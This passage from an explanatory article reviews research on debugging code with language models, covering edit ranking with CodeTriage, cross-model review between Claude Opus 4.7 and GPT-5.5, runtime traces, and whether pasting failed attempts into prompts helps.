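The repair model now writes the program for the second edit, and the software tests it. If the small model had wrongly ranked the first edit higher, the new program would fail and three more proposals would join the list, perhaps including a return to `s[n // 2]`. But the averaging edit would still be on the list and could be tried next. An ordinary chat has no such list, so an idea the model passed over on the first turn may never come up again.

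On 5,001 faulty programs, CodeTriage needed an average of 11.54 revisions to find a fix, 21% fewer than the 14.59 needed by the strongest competing method. Choosing edits at random took 16.54. All of these programs had a fix within four steps, so the figures don't cover bugs that the repair model can't solve.

The advantage shrank when Sharony and colleagues used the same small model with eleven other repair models. With up to 16 revisions, CodeTriage solved 84.8% of problems and REx solved 83.8%. Most of the benefit of searching over attempts may therefore come from keeping alternatives open, which both methods do, rather than from ranking them well.

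### Asking a second model

Programmers often paste a stubborn bug into a different assistant. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a related practice with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 116 medium and hard competition problems. One model wrote a program, then either the other model or the same one reviewed it in a new prompt and returned a final version. The reviewer received the problem and the program, but it couldn't run code and wasn't told whether the program had failed.

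Claude's review raised GPT-5.5's success rate from 71.6% to 89.7%, but GPT-5.5's review lowered Claude's from 91.4% to 82.8%, mainly by breaking programs that worked. A user with a failing program has no working code for a reviewer to break, so the number of failures each reviewer fixed is more relevant to debugging than the change in overall success rate.

| Writer | Failed programs | Fixed by Claude | Fixed by GPT-5.5 | Working programs broken by Claude | Working programs broken by GPT-5.5 |
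|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 33 | 26 | 21 | 5 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 13 |

GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of its own 33 failures just by reviewing them in a new prompt. Claude fixed five more. On Claude's ten failures, the two models did equally well. The new prompt and second attempt seem to have mattered more than changing models, although ten failures are too few to be sure.

Using the stronger model from the start was also cheaper. Claude alone cost about $0.23 per problem and solved 91.4%, while GPT-5.5 with Claude's review cost $0.44 and solved 89.7%. Xiang and colleagues tested only a single review, so their results don't show how a second model would handle a bug that several attempts had already failed to fix.

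### Several explanations, and evidence from the running program

People often suggest asking the model for several possible causes before it writes any code. This is plausible advice, particularly when the model has fixed on one wrong cause, but these experiments don't test it. CodeTriage works roughly this way, but every method in its comparison chose from the same three proposals, so the trial doesn't show whether three are better than one.

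Giving the model runtime evidence has better support. Models resubmitted identical programs less often when given Adnan and Kuhn's traces, which software collected automatically. Asking a model to add print statements is an easier way to apply the same idea, but it depends on the model printing the right values and on someone reading them. Otherwise it can turn into what Kim and Yegge call a "debug loop spiral".

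### Does a list of failed attempts help?

Users stuck in a loop often write something like "do not do this again" and paste in the failed code. This shows the model what to avoid, but it also repeats that code in the model's context. None of the experiments here compares pasting the failed code with describing the same failures in words, or with not mentioning them, with everything else held equal.

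The closest evidence suggests that lists containing failed code may not help. Xia and Zhang's models did no better when they saw failed patches marked only as wrong. In both CigaR and *Feedback That Backfires*, models repeated themselves more when the prompt contained failed code. Much larger models may respond differently.

IRRI's notes come closest to a list in words. They record lessons from past repairs, while the prompt for each new program contains only a starting program and the chosen instruction. Tanaka and Sato didn't test IRRI without the notes, so its good results may come from returning to the starting programs rather than from the notes.

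A list of things to avoid can also rule out the correct answer. After four failed attempts at a median function, a user might write "do not use `s[n // 2]` or `s[(n - 1) // 2]`", but the correct function uses both. The user could instead write "Returning a single element fails for even-length lists", which rules out every failed answer and still allows the fix. Leaving out the code also seems safer on the present evidence. If exact repeats are the main problem, software can compare each new program with the failed ones and reject a match without showing the model any of them, much as Jiang and colleagues filtered out repeated answers.
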